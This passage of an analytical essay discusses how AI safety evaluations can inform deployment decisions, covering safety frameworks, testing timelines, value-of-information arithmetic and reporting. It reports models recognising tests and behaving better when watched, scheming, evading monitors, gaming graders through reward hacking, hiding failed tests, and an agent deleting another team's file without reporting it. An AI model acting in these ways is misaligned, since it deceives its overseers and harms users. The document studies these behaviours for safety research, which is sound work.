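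Days later Anthropic gave two answers of its own, which Zinner (2026) compares in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company did not consider the threshold met by the model, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a model and the second is about the company's direction.

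A researcher who measured only whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold would have missed the forecast that decided the matter. It also helps to know what follows from crossing it. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold calls for stronger security and closer monitoring, and can make an outside review compulsory, but it does not stop a release. The review is compulsory only if a particular model has crossed the threshold, so a declaration based on future models leaves some doubt about whether the next risk report will need one.

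### How specific the frameworks are

The gaps in the three frameworks are typical of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It records a score, the relevant quotations and the reasoning for each company on each criterion. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

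Governance, which includes decision-making, showed the widest gap between common and best practice. The median score was 20%, but a company that adopted the best practice in the group for each measure would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas methods of analysing AI risk may still need to be invented. If so, some of the missing rules would be fairly easy to write.

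Many companies documented no executive responsible for managing risk, and the median score on this criterion was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The frameworks often did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" even for serious steps such as pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so a researcher could not tell in advance which result would mean "no go".

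These scores are based on documents, and a company may have a capable risk officer it never mentions, or promise a good procedure and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved subjective judgement. One of them, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier work that supplied the criteria. A company that scores zero for a risk officer may still have someone responsible. OpenAI's 2025 framework included no such officer but named the person who makes the final decision, which is more useful to a researcher.

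The results also predate five new versions of Anthropic's policy, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4 in July. It is hard to guess how the newest would score, because the company added regular risk reports and a route to outside review but gave up its general commitment to pause. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies weakened their commitments without clear justification. They recommend that companies keep change logs, as Anthropic does, so that outsiders can see what was changed and why.

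### Legal duties

The law adds readers outside the company, some of whom set deadlines. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have legal obligations, and they can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. They must also submit a report on each covered model, normally by the time it goes on the European market. After a serious incident, they have two to fifteen days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

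California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal use as well as public release. By the day they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments for it. They must send the state's emergency services office summaries of any such assessments of internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The office therefore regularly receives evidence that might otherwise stay with a dozen staff. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

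California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This may give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since a precise rule is easier to break. Anthropic handles some of the legal requirements in separate documents, and its *Voluntary commitments* lists a Frontier Compliance Framework beside the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. A researcher who reads only the Responsible Scaling Policy may miss the rules that a state can enforce.

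Neither the EU code nor SB 53 makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model. The US federal government's role before release is voluntary. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that the government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 under a framework that gave the government early access for safety tests, and that the model went live on 9 July. In September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary commitments. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to go further, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes compulsory risk assessments,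 testing and audits.

Legal deadlines are useful to a researcher because a company has to prepare its evidence before them. But they are a poor guide to when the company decides, since it can do so weeks earlier and write the report afterwards.

### Testing before release

For several years, outside testers complained mainly that they had too little time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Access varied widely, from more than 20 working days for some external reviewers to none before release for others. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* concluded that outside evaluators still lacked the time and access for rigorous tests.

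Testers also need access to the right version of the model. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had given assessors both early checkpoints of its o3 model, which are copies saved during training, and the final launch candidates. Early copies give testers more time, but the company may change the model or its safeguards before launch.

This happened with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own testers found the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test that final version before release. The institute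 had evidently reached the right people in time to prompt a repair, but it could not give them or the public independent evidence that the repair worked.

Giving testers another two weeks before launch would have helped there. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that this would still be too late for some risks. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says external deployment is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since it began inside a test and even a perfect evaluation just before release would not have prevented it.

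Apollo also argues that testing only at the end of training may miss scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* sets out two conditions that a scheming model must meet to escape detection. It must be good at acting covertly, and its reasoning must be too obscure for people to work out what it would have done in other circumstances. If either condition fails, testers can find robust evidence of scheming. Testing only the final checkpoint assumes that at least one condition will still fail by then. An earlier checkpoint might be worse at hiding its scheming, or reason more openly, and so reveal signs that would no longer be visible after further training.

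There is some reason to worry about the final checkpoint. Forkast reports that in Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The model may have suspected a test less often, or it may have written its suspicions down less often, and we can't tell which from the lower rate alone.

Apollo Research accepts that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders could. It argues for involving outsiders because they can pool expertise in scheming across several companies, and can examine sensitive material and publish only their conclusion. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it would be an obvious candidate to do the work. No one has shown that earlier checkpoints of a real scheming model would reveal its scheming. The argument does establish that final tests could miss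 such a model, which is enough to justify trying earlier tests but not to estimate how much safety a company would gain from them.

Early tests also can't replace late ones, because a model that behaves well halfway through training may change by the end, and the safeguards for its public release may not exist yet. Testing a checkpoint best informs the decisions that come next, such as whether to continue the run, change the training or let staff use the model. UK AISI favours testing at intervals throughout a model's life: when the model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when the developer adds major tools or updates, and when outside advances make it more capable. Each of these events requires its own decision, and so has its own deadline.

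### Three ways to miss a decision

A researcher can seem diligent while reporting a finding to the wrong person. Suppose she discovers that a new model sometimes hides failed tests when it writes code unattended. She sends the result to the team preparing the public launch because that team already has a meeting scheduled. The launch team reasons that customers will approve each change by hand, and files the result. Meanwhile, the company's own engineers have been running the model unattended for a month, and the research leaders who allowed this never hear about the finding. Sending the result to more people would have helped only if one of them had authority over internal use.

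A result can also reach the right person too late to affect the decision it addresses. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). If a researcher there had spent the month assessing whether the next model was ready for the public, the company had now settled that question, for the time being, on other grounds. Some of that work might still inform a decision about internal use or the conditions for ending the pause. It would be much easier to reuse if the researcher had tested the model both in the form meant for customers and as staff use it, with staff permissions and monitoring.

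The most common mistake is probably finishing too late, and careful studies are especially prone to it. METR's review of Anthropic drew on about eleven weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and on interviews with staff. It went much deeper than a few days of pre-launch testing could. But it assessed models as they stood on 15 July, and METR published it on 5 November, four days before the date on the system card for Mythos 5.2, so it could not affect the choices Anthropic had made in July. Deployment decisions recur, though, as do Anthropic's risk reports. Researchers who know a study will take months can design it for the next report and choose questions that will still matter when the current model is out of date.

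## Choosing research questions whose answers could change the decision

Once a researcher knows the options and their deadlines, she can ask whether any possible result of an experiment would lead the decision-maker to choose differently. If none would, the experiment has no value for that decision, however well she runs it. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much better people can expect to choose with a result than without it. This value depends on the choice as well as the experiment, so the same experiment may be valuable to one company and useless to another.

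### A worked example

Suppose a developer must choose between releasing a model to everyone and restricting it to vetted customers. All figures are illustrative. There is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden flaw. Full release would cause a loss of 100 units if the model is flawed, counting all the harm it does, and no loss if it is sound. Restriction would cause a loss of 5 units either way, mostly from lost sales and from benefits that other customers miss.

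Without a test, full release has an expected loss of 10 units (10% of 100). Restriction has a loss of 5, so the developer should restrict the model.

The developer could now run a test that catches 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would have the flaw and 900 would not. The test would flag 80 flawed models and 90 sound ones, and pass the other 20 flawed models and 810 sound ones. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 830 chance of being flawed, or about 2.4%. Fully releasing it would lead to an average loss of 2.4 units, which is better than restricting it. A model that fails has an 80 in 170 chance of being flawed, or 47%, so the developer should restrict it.

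A developer that follows the test loses 5 units on each of the 170 models it restricts and 100 on each of the 20 flawed models the test misses. The total is 2,850 units, or 2.85 per model. Without the test, the developer would lose 5 per model, so the test is worth 2.15 units per model. If running it would add a larger loss than that, including any loss from delay, the developer should skip it.

Evaluation awareness can eliminate this value. Suppose that half of the flawed models that would have failed the test recognise it and behave well instead. The test then catches only 40% of flaws. Of the 870 models that pass, 60 are flawed, so a model with a clean result still has a 6.9% chance of the flaw. Full release would carry an expected loss of 6.9 units, so restriction is better even after a clean result. Restriction is also better after an alarm, so the test cannot change which option is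 best and has no value. A developer who trusted the clean result and released the model would lose 6.65 units on average, more than if nobody had run the test.

| | No test | Test catches 80% of flaws | Test catches 40% of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw after a clean result | 10% (no result) | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| Expected cost of full release unless the test raises an alarm | 10 | 2.85 | 6.65 |
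| Expected cost of restricting whatever happens | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Best policy | Restrict | Follow the test | Restrict |
| Value of the test | – | 2.15 | 0 |

The break-even point lies between the two tests. If the test catches a share *d* of flaws, the expected loss from following it is 5 × (0.1*d* + 0.09) + 100 × 0.1 × (1 − *d*), or 10.45 − 9.5*d*. This equals 5 when *d* is about 57%. Improving the test from 20% to 50% would be a real scientific advance, but it would not help with this decision.

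A weak test may still be worth running if the developer would otherwise release the model. Suppose the chance of a flaw is only 3%, so that full release has an expected loss of 3 units and is the better choice without a test. An alarm from the 40% test would raise the chance of a flaw to 11%, which is enough to justify restriction. Although a clean result would leave the decision unchanged, running the test reduces the expected loss by about two-thirds of a unit. Researchers therefore need to know what the company will do if they find nothing, because a test too weak to justify a release may be strong enough to stop one.

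The example omits the developer's options to delay, retrain or add monitoring, and a study that finds the cause of a flaw may be worth more than one that only detects it. It also treats every flaw as equally harmful, although flaws that involve hiding from tests are probably worse than average. It ignores anything the result might contribute to later decisions, as well as who bears the loss. If the developer counted only 20 of the 100 units because the rest fell on outsiders, its expected loss from full release would be 2 units and it would go ahead without a test. Two people who agreed on all the evidence could therefore still disagree about the release because they counted losses to outsiders differently.

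Nobody can measure the 10% or the 100 precisely either. But the arithmetic still gives a useful threshold. With the losses assumed here, the developer should restrict the model whenever the chance of a flaw is above 5%. People who could never agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 5%, or on what evidence would move it across that threshold.

### How much a clean result can tell

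Real tests seem to resemble the 80% test for some models and the 40% test for others. In February 2026 Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) describe what is evidently the same case, in which the evaluator held back because the model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that the results would have been unreliable. Withholding the assessment was more useful than publishing a clean result with a caveat, which readers could easily have taken as reassurance.

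In May Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. In July Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models, but Sol may have recognised some of the tests without saying so.

Heidari and colleagues built a probe, a simple mathematical test of the activity inside a model, for six openly available models. They derived it from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then applied the probe to real user conversations and to questions from a benchmark that measures honesty. Given a random conversation and a random benchmark question, the probe at each model's best layer picked out the benchmark question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50%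 for guessing.

The models seldom mentioned that they might be in a test. Another AI model checked 3,000 answers to the honesty questions from each model and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. Models were not reliably more likely to mention a test on prompts that the probe scored as more test-like. For most of the models, the probe's scores were no more closely related to these mentions than scores from a probe pointing in a random direction. Counting the mentions is therefore a poor way to estimate what a model has recognised.

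The largest model in this study had 49 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the findings may not hold for frontier models. The probe may also be detecting some of the differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary conversation. Most importantly, the study measured whether models distinguish tests from real use, and a model might do so without behaving differently.

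During Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before release, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text also revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool works. One copy of the model writes a description of the activity, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activity.

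Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so the team checked the tool indirectly. It reported suspicion more often on test transcripts than on real customer traffic, and less often after researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. The tool also reports false details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, it might name a king whom the text never mentions. The team therefore relies more on recurring themes than on any single detail. Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need access to models' internals too, because a capable and deceptive model could otherwise appear harmless in their tests.

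The most relevant question for a release decision is whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing models' awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. These were 2025 models, and the size of the effect may be quite different now. The design is still good because it estimates how much misbehaviour an ordinary test would miss. Researchers have to apply it with care, since one model returned empty answers when Heidari and colleagues altered its internal activity too strongly.

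How many flaws a set of tests misses depends on which scenarios make the model suspect a test, as well as how often it does. Claude Mythos Preview privately suspected a test in 29% of transcripts. If those were a random selection, a flaw would still have had plenty of chances to appear in the other 71%. If they were the most tempting scenarios, which often look the most artificial, the tests could have missed nearly everything that mattered. An evaluator who reports the rate of suspicion should also report which scenarios caused it.

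When a study could not change the decision, it is sometimes better to choose another question. In the worked example, a behavioural test with 40% detection could not change the decision, but a study of monitoring might. If it found that monitoring would cut the harm from a flawed model from 100 units to 40, the expected loss from full release would fall to 4 units, less than that from restriction, and the developer could go ahead without knowing whether the flaw existed. A monitoring study also depends less on deceiving the model, because testers can instruct it to misbehave and see whether the monitor notices. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes evaded the monitors. However, a model might try harder to evade monitors on its own account than under instruction, so this approach could overestimate how well monitoring works.

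### Agreeing the question before the test

Researchers cannot fill in all the numbers in such a calculation on their own. They may know how often a test misses a flaw, but the people deciding know more about what a delay would cost and which options they would seriously consider. Before testing begins, the two groups should agree on those options and on what result would make the decision-maker switch between them, and write that threshold down.

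Suppose the researcher in the invented release meeting, who found false reports in 7% of 2,000 tasks, had met the head of product a month earlier. They might have agreed that a rate above 10% on these deliberately tempting tasks would rule out release without extra monitoring. The researcher would then have needed only 400 tasks to show that the model was below 10%, because her estimate would have been 7%, plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points. She could have used the other 1,600 runs for the questions that came up in the meeting, such as how the current model compared and whether the monitoring caught false reports.

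If the head of product had been unable to name any result that would change the plan, that would also have been useful to the researcher, who could have moved to a question about monitoring or taken the problem to someone with more authority.

A written threshold helps guard against motivated reasoning. People who want to launch will look for reasons why the test was unrealistic after a bad result, but are unlikely to look after a good one. Researchers are similarly tempted to search their data for the most alarming number. Writing down what will happen if the result is inconclusive also helps, since the developers' safety frameworks set no default for that case.

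Thresholds can also do harm. A company may press for one that its model is sure to pass, or agree only to questions whose answers it expects to like, which is one form of capture. Any list of questions is also limited to what people thought of in advance. The most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only after staff started using it, so an agreement should leave room for findings that nobody anticipated.

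Anthropic has published an example of a success test written before the result. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of all participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Outsiders can see that the goal came first, but the standard was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which leaves room for judgement, and Anthropic did the judging. Missing the goal would not have stopped a release, because it was a research goal.

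Apollo has proposed organising assessments around a developer's own safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence in order to continue safely:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
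- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- People would detect reasoning that led towards it.

Evaluation awareness most directly undermines the second claim. Evaluators can examine the others partly through training records, logs of real use and tests of the monitors, so a model that recognised every behavioural test would not necessarily invalidate the whole assessment. One confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim, but proving it is much harder because that depends on how much internal use the company monitors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Each claim therefore needs an agreed consequence if it turns out to be false.

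Joint agenda-setting can leave some decisions to one side. OpenAI has arranged for METR to examine its largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR will set its own priorities within that run, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That gives METR more say over the questions than the scientists had in the Nebraska groundwater project. This seems wise because OpenAI, unlike the Nebraska farmers, profits from a favourable answer.

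### Agendas that followed users' needs

OpenAI and Apollo's work on scheming shows how a research agenda can develop through several rounds of choosing questions this way. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of six frontier models and found that several could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. For a developer, the obvious next question was whether training could prevent scheming. The two organisations studied this together and published results in September 2025. Their method, a form of deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. The training significantly reduced covert misbehaviour but did not eliminate it.

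The result was less useful because the models were also getting better at recognising the tests. Training might have made them less likely to scheme, or just more careful when they detected that they were being observed. A developer deciding whether to rely on the method would want to know which, because only the first would protect people after release.

Later joint work investigated that ambiguity. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises two further studies. One showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. The other, published in July 2026, showed that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what they think the grader wants over the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. Visible misbehaviour may therefore fall partly because a model has learned what graders reward.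 In November OpenAI and Apollo announced a four-month pilot to investigate the four claims about subversion, using evidence from training and internal use as well as tests.

This is close to what the climate researchers recommended. The partners kept working together, and each answer led them to a more useful question. However, the research mainly informed choices about training, which can be as important as the release that follows.

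Anthropic's interpretability team has made a broader change, which Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. For years the team mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is working on monitors for misaligned thinking that models do not put into words, and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic science.

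Lindsey argues that the research is both needed and feasible. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Anthropic also had to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real systems, and those investigations often depended on what the model was "thinking". Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text was going well. Such translation tools already support Anthropic's production monitors, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

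The demand in this case seems to come mainly from people who monitor models and investigate failures, and only indirectly from executives choosing between release options. Those people may be a better source of questions because they need answers after every release. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's first language being Russian. The team then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Counting the Russian replies would have revealed the problem but not the data that needed fixing.

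Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Evaluation awareness threatens the evidence behind every release, which probably helps explain why that work persuaded researchers that their methods had an immediate use.

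### Research that nobody requested

If leading teams all work on the problems developers have now, they may neglect research that no developer would request, since decision-makers can only ask for answers they can imagine getting.

Research on evaluation awareness supports this argument. Heidari and colleagues connect it to theoretical work from 2019 and 2022 on models that behave differently during training or under oversight. In 2019 no release decision could plausibly have depended on whether a model recognised a test, and a strict rule of answering only decision-makers' questions would have excluded this work. By late 2025 Hobbhahn was describing models that searched for the grading script during tests and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Researchers had at least some of the ideas they needed because others had worked on the problem before it mattered in practice.

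The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, is making a long bet of this kind on estimating the risk of rare failures, which testing can easily miss. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of including a failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to estimate such risks from the model's structure. Researchers would watch for structure as training adds it, use it to improve a mathematical estimate of the model's behaviour, and calculate the probability of catastrophic failure from that estimate. They could then train the model to reduce that probability. The method would not require anyone to observe a failure, and it would avoid much of the problem of evaluation awareness because it would not rely on how the model behaves in a test. But Winer presents it as a hoped-for pipeline with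 several parts still missing, and no one planning a release this winter can use it.

Basic research can also show that a practical field has been solving the wrong problem. Interpretability researchers had long believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many therefore trained a second model to untangle the first, and studied the second model instead. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that they misread the evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that early image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of last-layer neurons were in networks with later improvements to the architecture.

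Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely, but it comes from the same company, Goodfire, and Cammarata is a co-author. If the hypothesis is right, researchers may be able to study networks much more directly. A manager who wanted a better monitor by spring would have had little reason to fund a re-examination of old image models. But The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* later reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work during talks with Goodfire, which now has researchers working inside OpenAI.

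These are examples of success or promise, and it would be easy to compile a longer list of basic research that led nowhere. The team behind Anthropic's long-term programme had worked for years before deciding that a full account of a network was too difficult to remain the main goal. Basic research can also take too long. If developers are going to make their most dangerous deployment decisions in the next two years, a method that takes ten years to mature will come too late to inform them.

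A value-of-information calculation can support research with a low chance of success if it covers more than one decision. In the worked example, improving a test from 40% to 80% detection is worth 2.15 units for a single release. If the improvement carried over to 20 later releases, it would be worth 43. A project with a 1 in 20 chance of producing that lasting improvement would then be worth 2.15 units, the same as a project certain to improve the test for one release. But nobody knows the true chance of success, and researchers who want funding have a reason to exaggerate it.

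It therefore seems a mistake to ask of every project which deployment decision it could change, though that is the right standard for a study meant to inform a particular release. For basic research, a manager can ask what new kind of test or safeguard it might make possible, and let people who understand the field judge whether the approach is plausible. There is no good evidence on how much of a safety budget should go to each kind of research. But if a company judged all its research by the next launch, then after several launches it would probably still be relying on tests its models had learned to recognise.

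## Presenting findings so that a decision-maker can weigh them

Decision-makers can seldom use a test result directly, even when the experiment was well chosen. Researchers have to work out what the result establishes about the model, argue that this will hold in real use, estimate how much harm could follow, and compare the options. They can easily jump from the result to the advice and leave the reader to guess at these steps.

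### From a test result to advice

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let customers leave a new coding agent unattended. A coding agent is a model that writes and runs software over many steps. The developer's researchers worry that the agent will delete other people's files. They run it 300 times on tasks where doing so would be a convenient shortcut, and it never does.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any safety evaluation what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Here, 300 runs without a deletion do not support the claim that the agent never deletes other people's files. If the agent fails in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of a completely clean test is (1 − *p*)^300. An agent that deletes files in 1% of runs would therefore still pass about 5% of such tests.

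By the usual 95% standard, 300 clean runs rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent runs without a failure. If customers use the agent 10 million times, a 1% failure rate would mean 100,000 deletions. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the researchers would need about three million clean runs.

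The upper limit depends on the number of runs, so it should not be read as a prediction. If the researchers had stopped after 30 clean runs, the limit would have been about 10%, or a million deletions. This figure is more alarming only because a shorter test provides less evidence about the agent. Researchers should therefore give their best estimate and the reasons for it along with the limit.

The rule also assumes independent runs. If the researchers wrote 25 tasks and ran each one 12 times, and the agent did much the same thing every time it saw a given task, they effectively have 25 runs and a limit of about 11%. Running each task a thousand times would not lower the limit much, so they would need to write new tasks.

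Evaluators also need to state which version of the model and which safeguards a claim covers. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the outer classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, whereas every version with full production safeguards refused them. Either result alone would mislead a decision-maker. After SecureBio reported the missing refusals, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers. OpenAI could act on the finding because it identified a configuration to fix and because SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings 18 days before the launch.

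Researchers could defend the claim that the coding agent, in the version and with the permissions that customers will get, deletes other people's files in less than about 1% of tasks like the 300 artificial ones they tested. They then need to explain how those tasks relate to customers' work. The researchers chose tempting tasks, so the rate in ordinary work may be much lower, but it may be higher if the agent behaved well because it recognised the test. Without this explanation, readers will mistake a limit for the artificial tasks for a limit on what will happen to customers.

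An estimate of risk combines the failure rate with how bad the failures would be and how many of them the safeguards would stop. Suppose one deletion in a hundred destroys something the customer cannot restore. At the 1% limit, 10 million uses would cause up to 1,000 permanent losses. If researchers give only the failure rate, each person at the meeting will have to guess the harm. One may imagine an afternoon's lost work and another the loss of a hospital database, and they can agree that 1% is acceptable without realizing they have different harms in mind.

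Finally, the researchers can show how each option would change the estimate. Releasing the agent as it is could mean up to 1,000 permanent losses. A monitor that stops 90% of deletions would reduce that to 100. Blocking the agent from deleting anything outside the customer's own project would prevent nearly all of them, but some legitimate tasks would fail. A decision-maker who hears only "up to 1,000 losses" cannot tell whether to accept that number, because they do not know how easily they could reduce it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that evaluation in general becomes an isolated exercise without a link to risk and to decisions such as deployment or rollback.

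Some researchers are reluctant to give advice because science can't settle how much harm is acceptable. They can give conditional advice instead. For instance, they could tell the head of product that the monitor is enough if the company will accept 200 permanent losses, but that the block is necessary if it will accept only 20. The company still has to choose the number, and everyone can see that it made that choice.

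### Rewriting a cheating rate

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats by passing the check on its work without doing the work properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, averaged over 25 scenarios. These averages are useful for ranking models, but someone deciding whether to release Fable for unattended coding would need to know much more.

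A decision-maker would first want to know which harm the cheating rate represents. Gray Swan counts several kinds of cheating, including tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. For unattended coding, this is much worse than fooling a scorer in a practice exercise, but a simple average counts the two equally.

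*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users posted online and gives some idea of how severity varies. About 79% of the incidents caused negligible or minor harm, 17% significant harm and 3.4% severe harm. Multiplying Gray Swan's rates by these shares would be unreliable, because only 6% of the incidents were reward hacking, nobody verified the reports, and a language model assigned the ratings. The collection also leaves out any cheating that users didn't notice.

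Some people treat minor cheating as a warning of something worse, a view quoted in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. This view has some support. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But it is still an argument about what the cheating rate implies, and a decision-maker should be able to see it as a separate step and question it.

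How often a model cheats also depends on how customers will use it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six frontier models, in which agents could see each other's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had succeeded. Across networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If customers will run agents in large teams, a low cheating rate for single agents could be badly misleading.

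The right comparison for Fable's cheating rate is the rate of whatever customers would use if the company held Fable back. Fable cheated in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's test, which suggests a large improvement over Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) but none over the more recent Claude Opus 5.5 (also 4.1%). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol alongside Astra, and Sol scored 1.1%, so this test gives little reason to choose between those two.

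Rates from other tests are a poor substitute. The UK's AI Security Institute tested several earlier models on hacking tasks, running each one 475 times. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Subtracting Gray Swan's figures from these would combine the difference between the models with the difference between the tasks.

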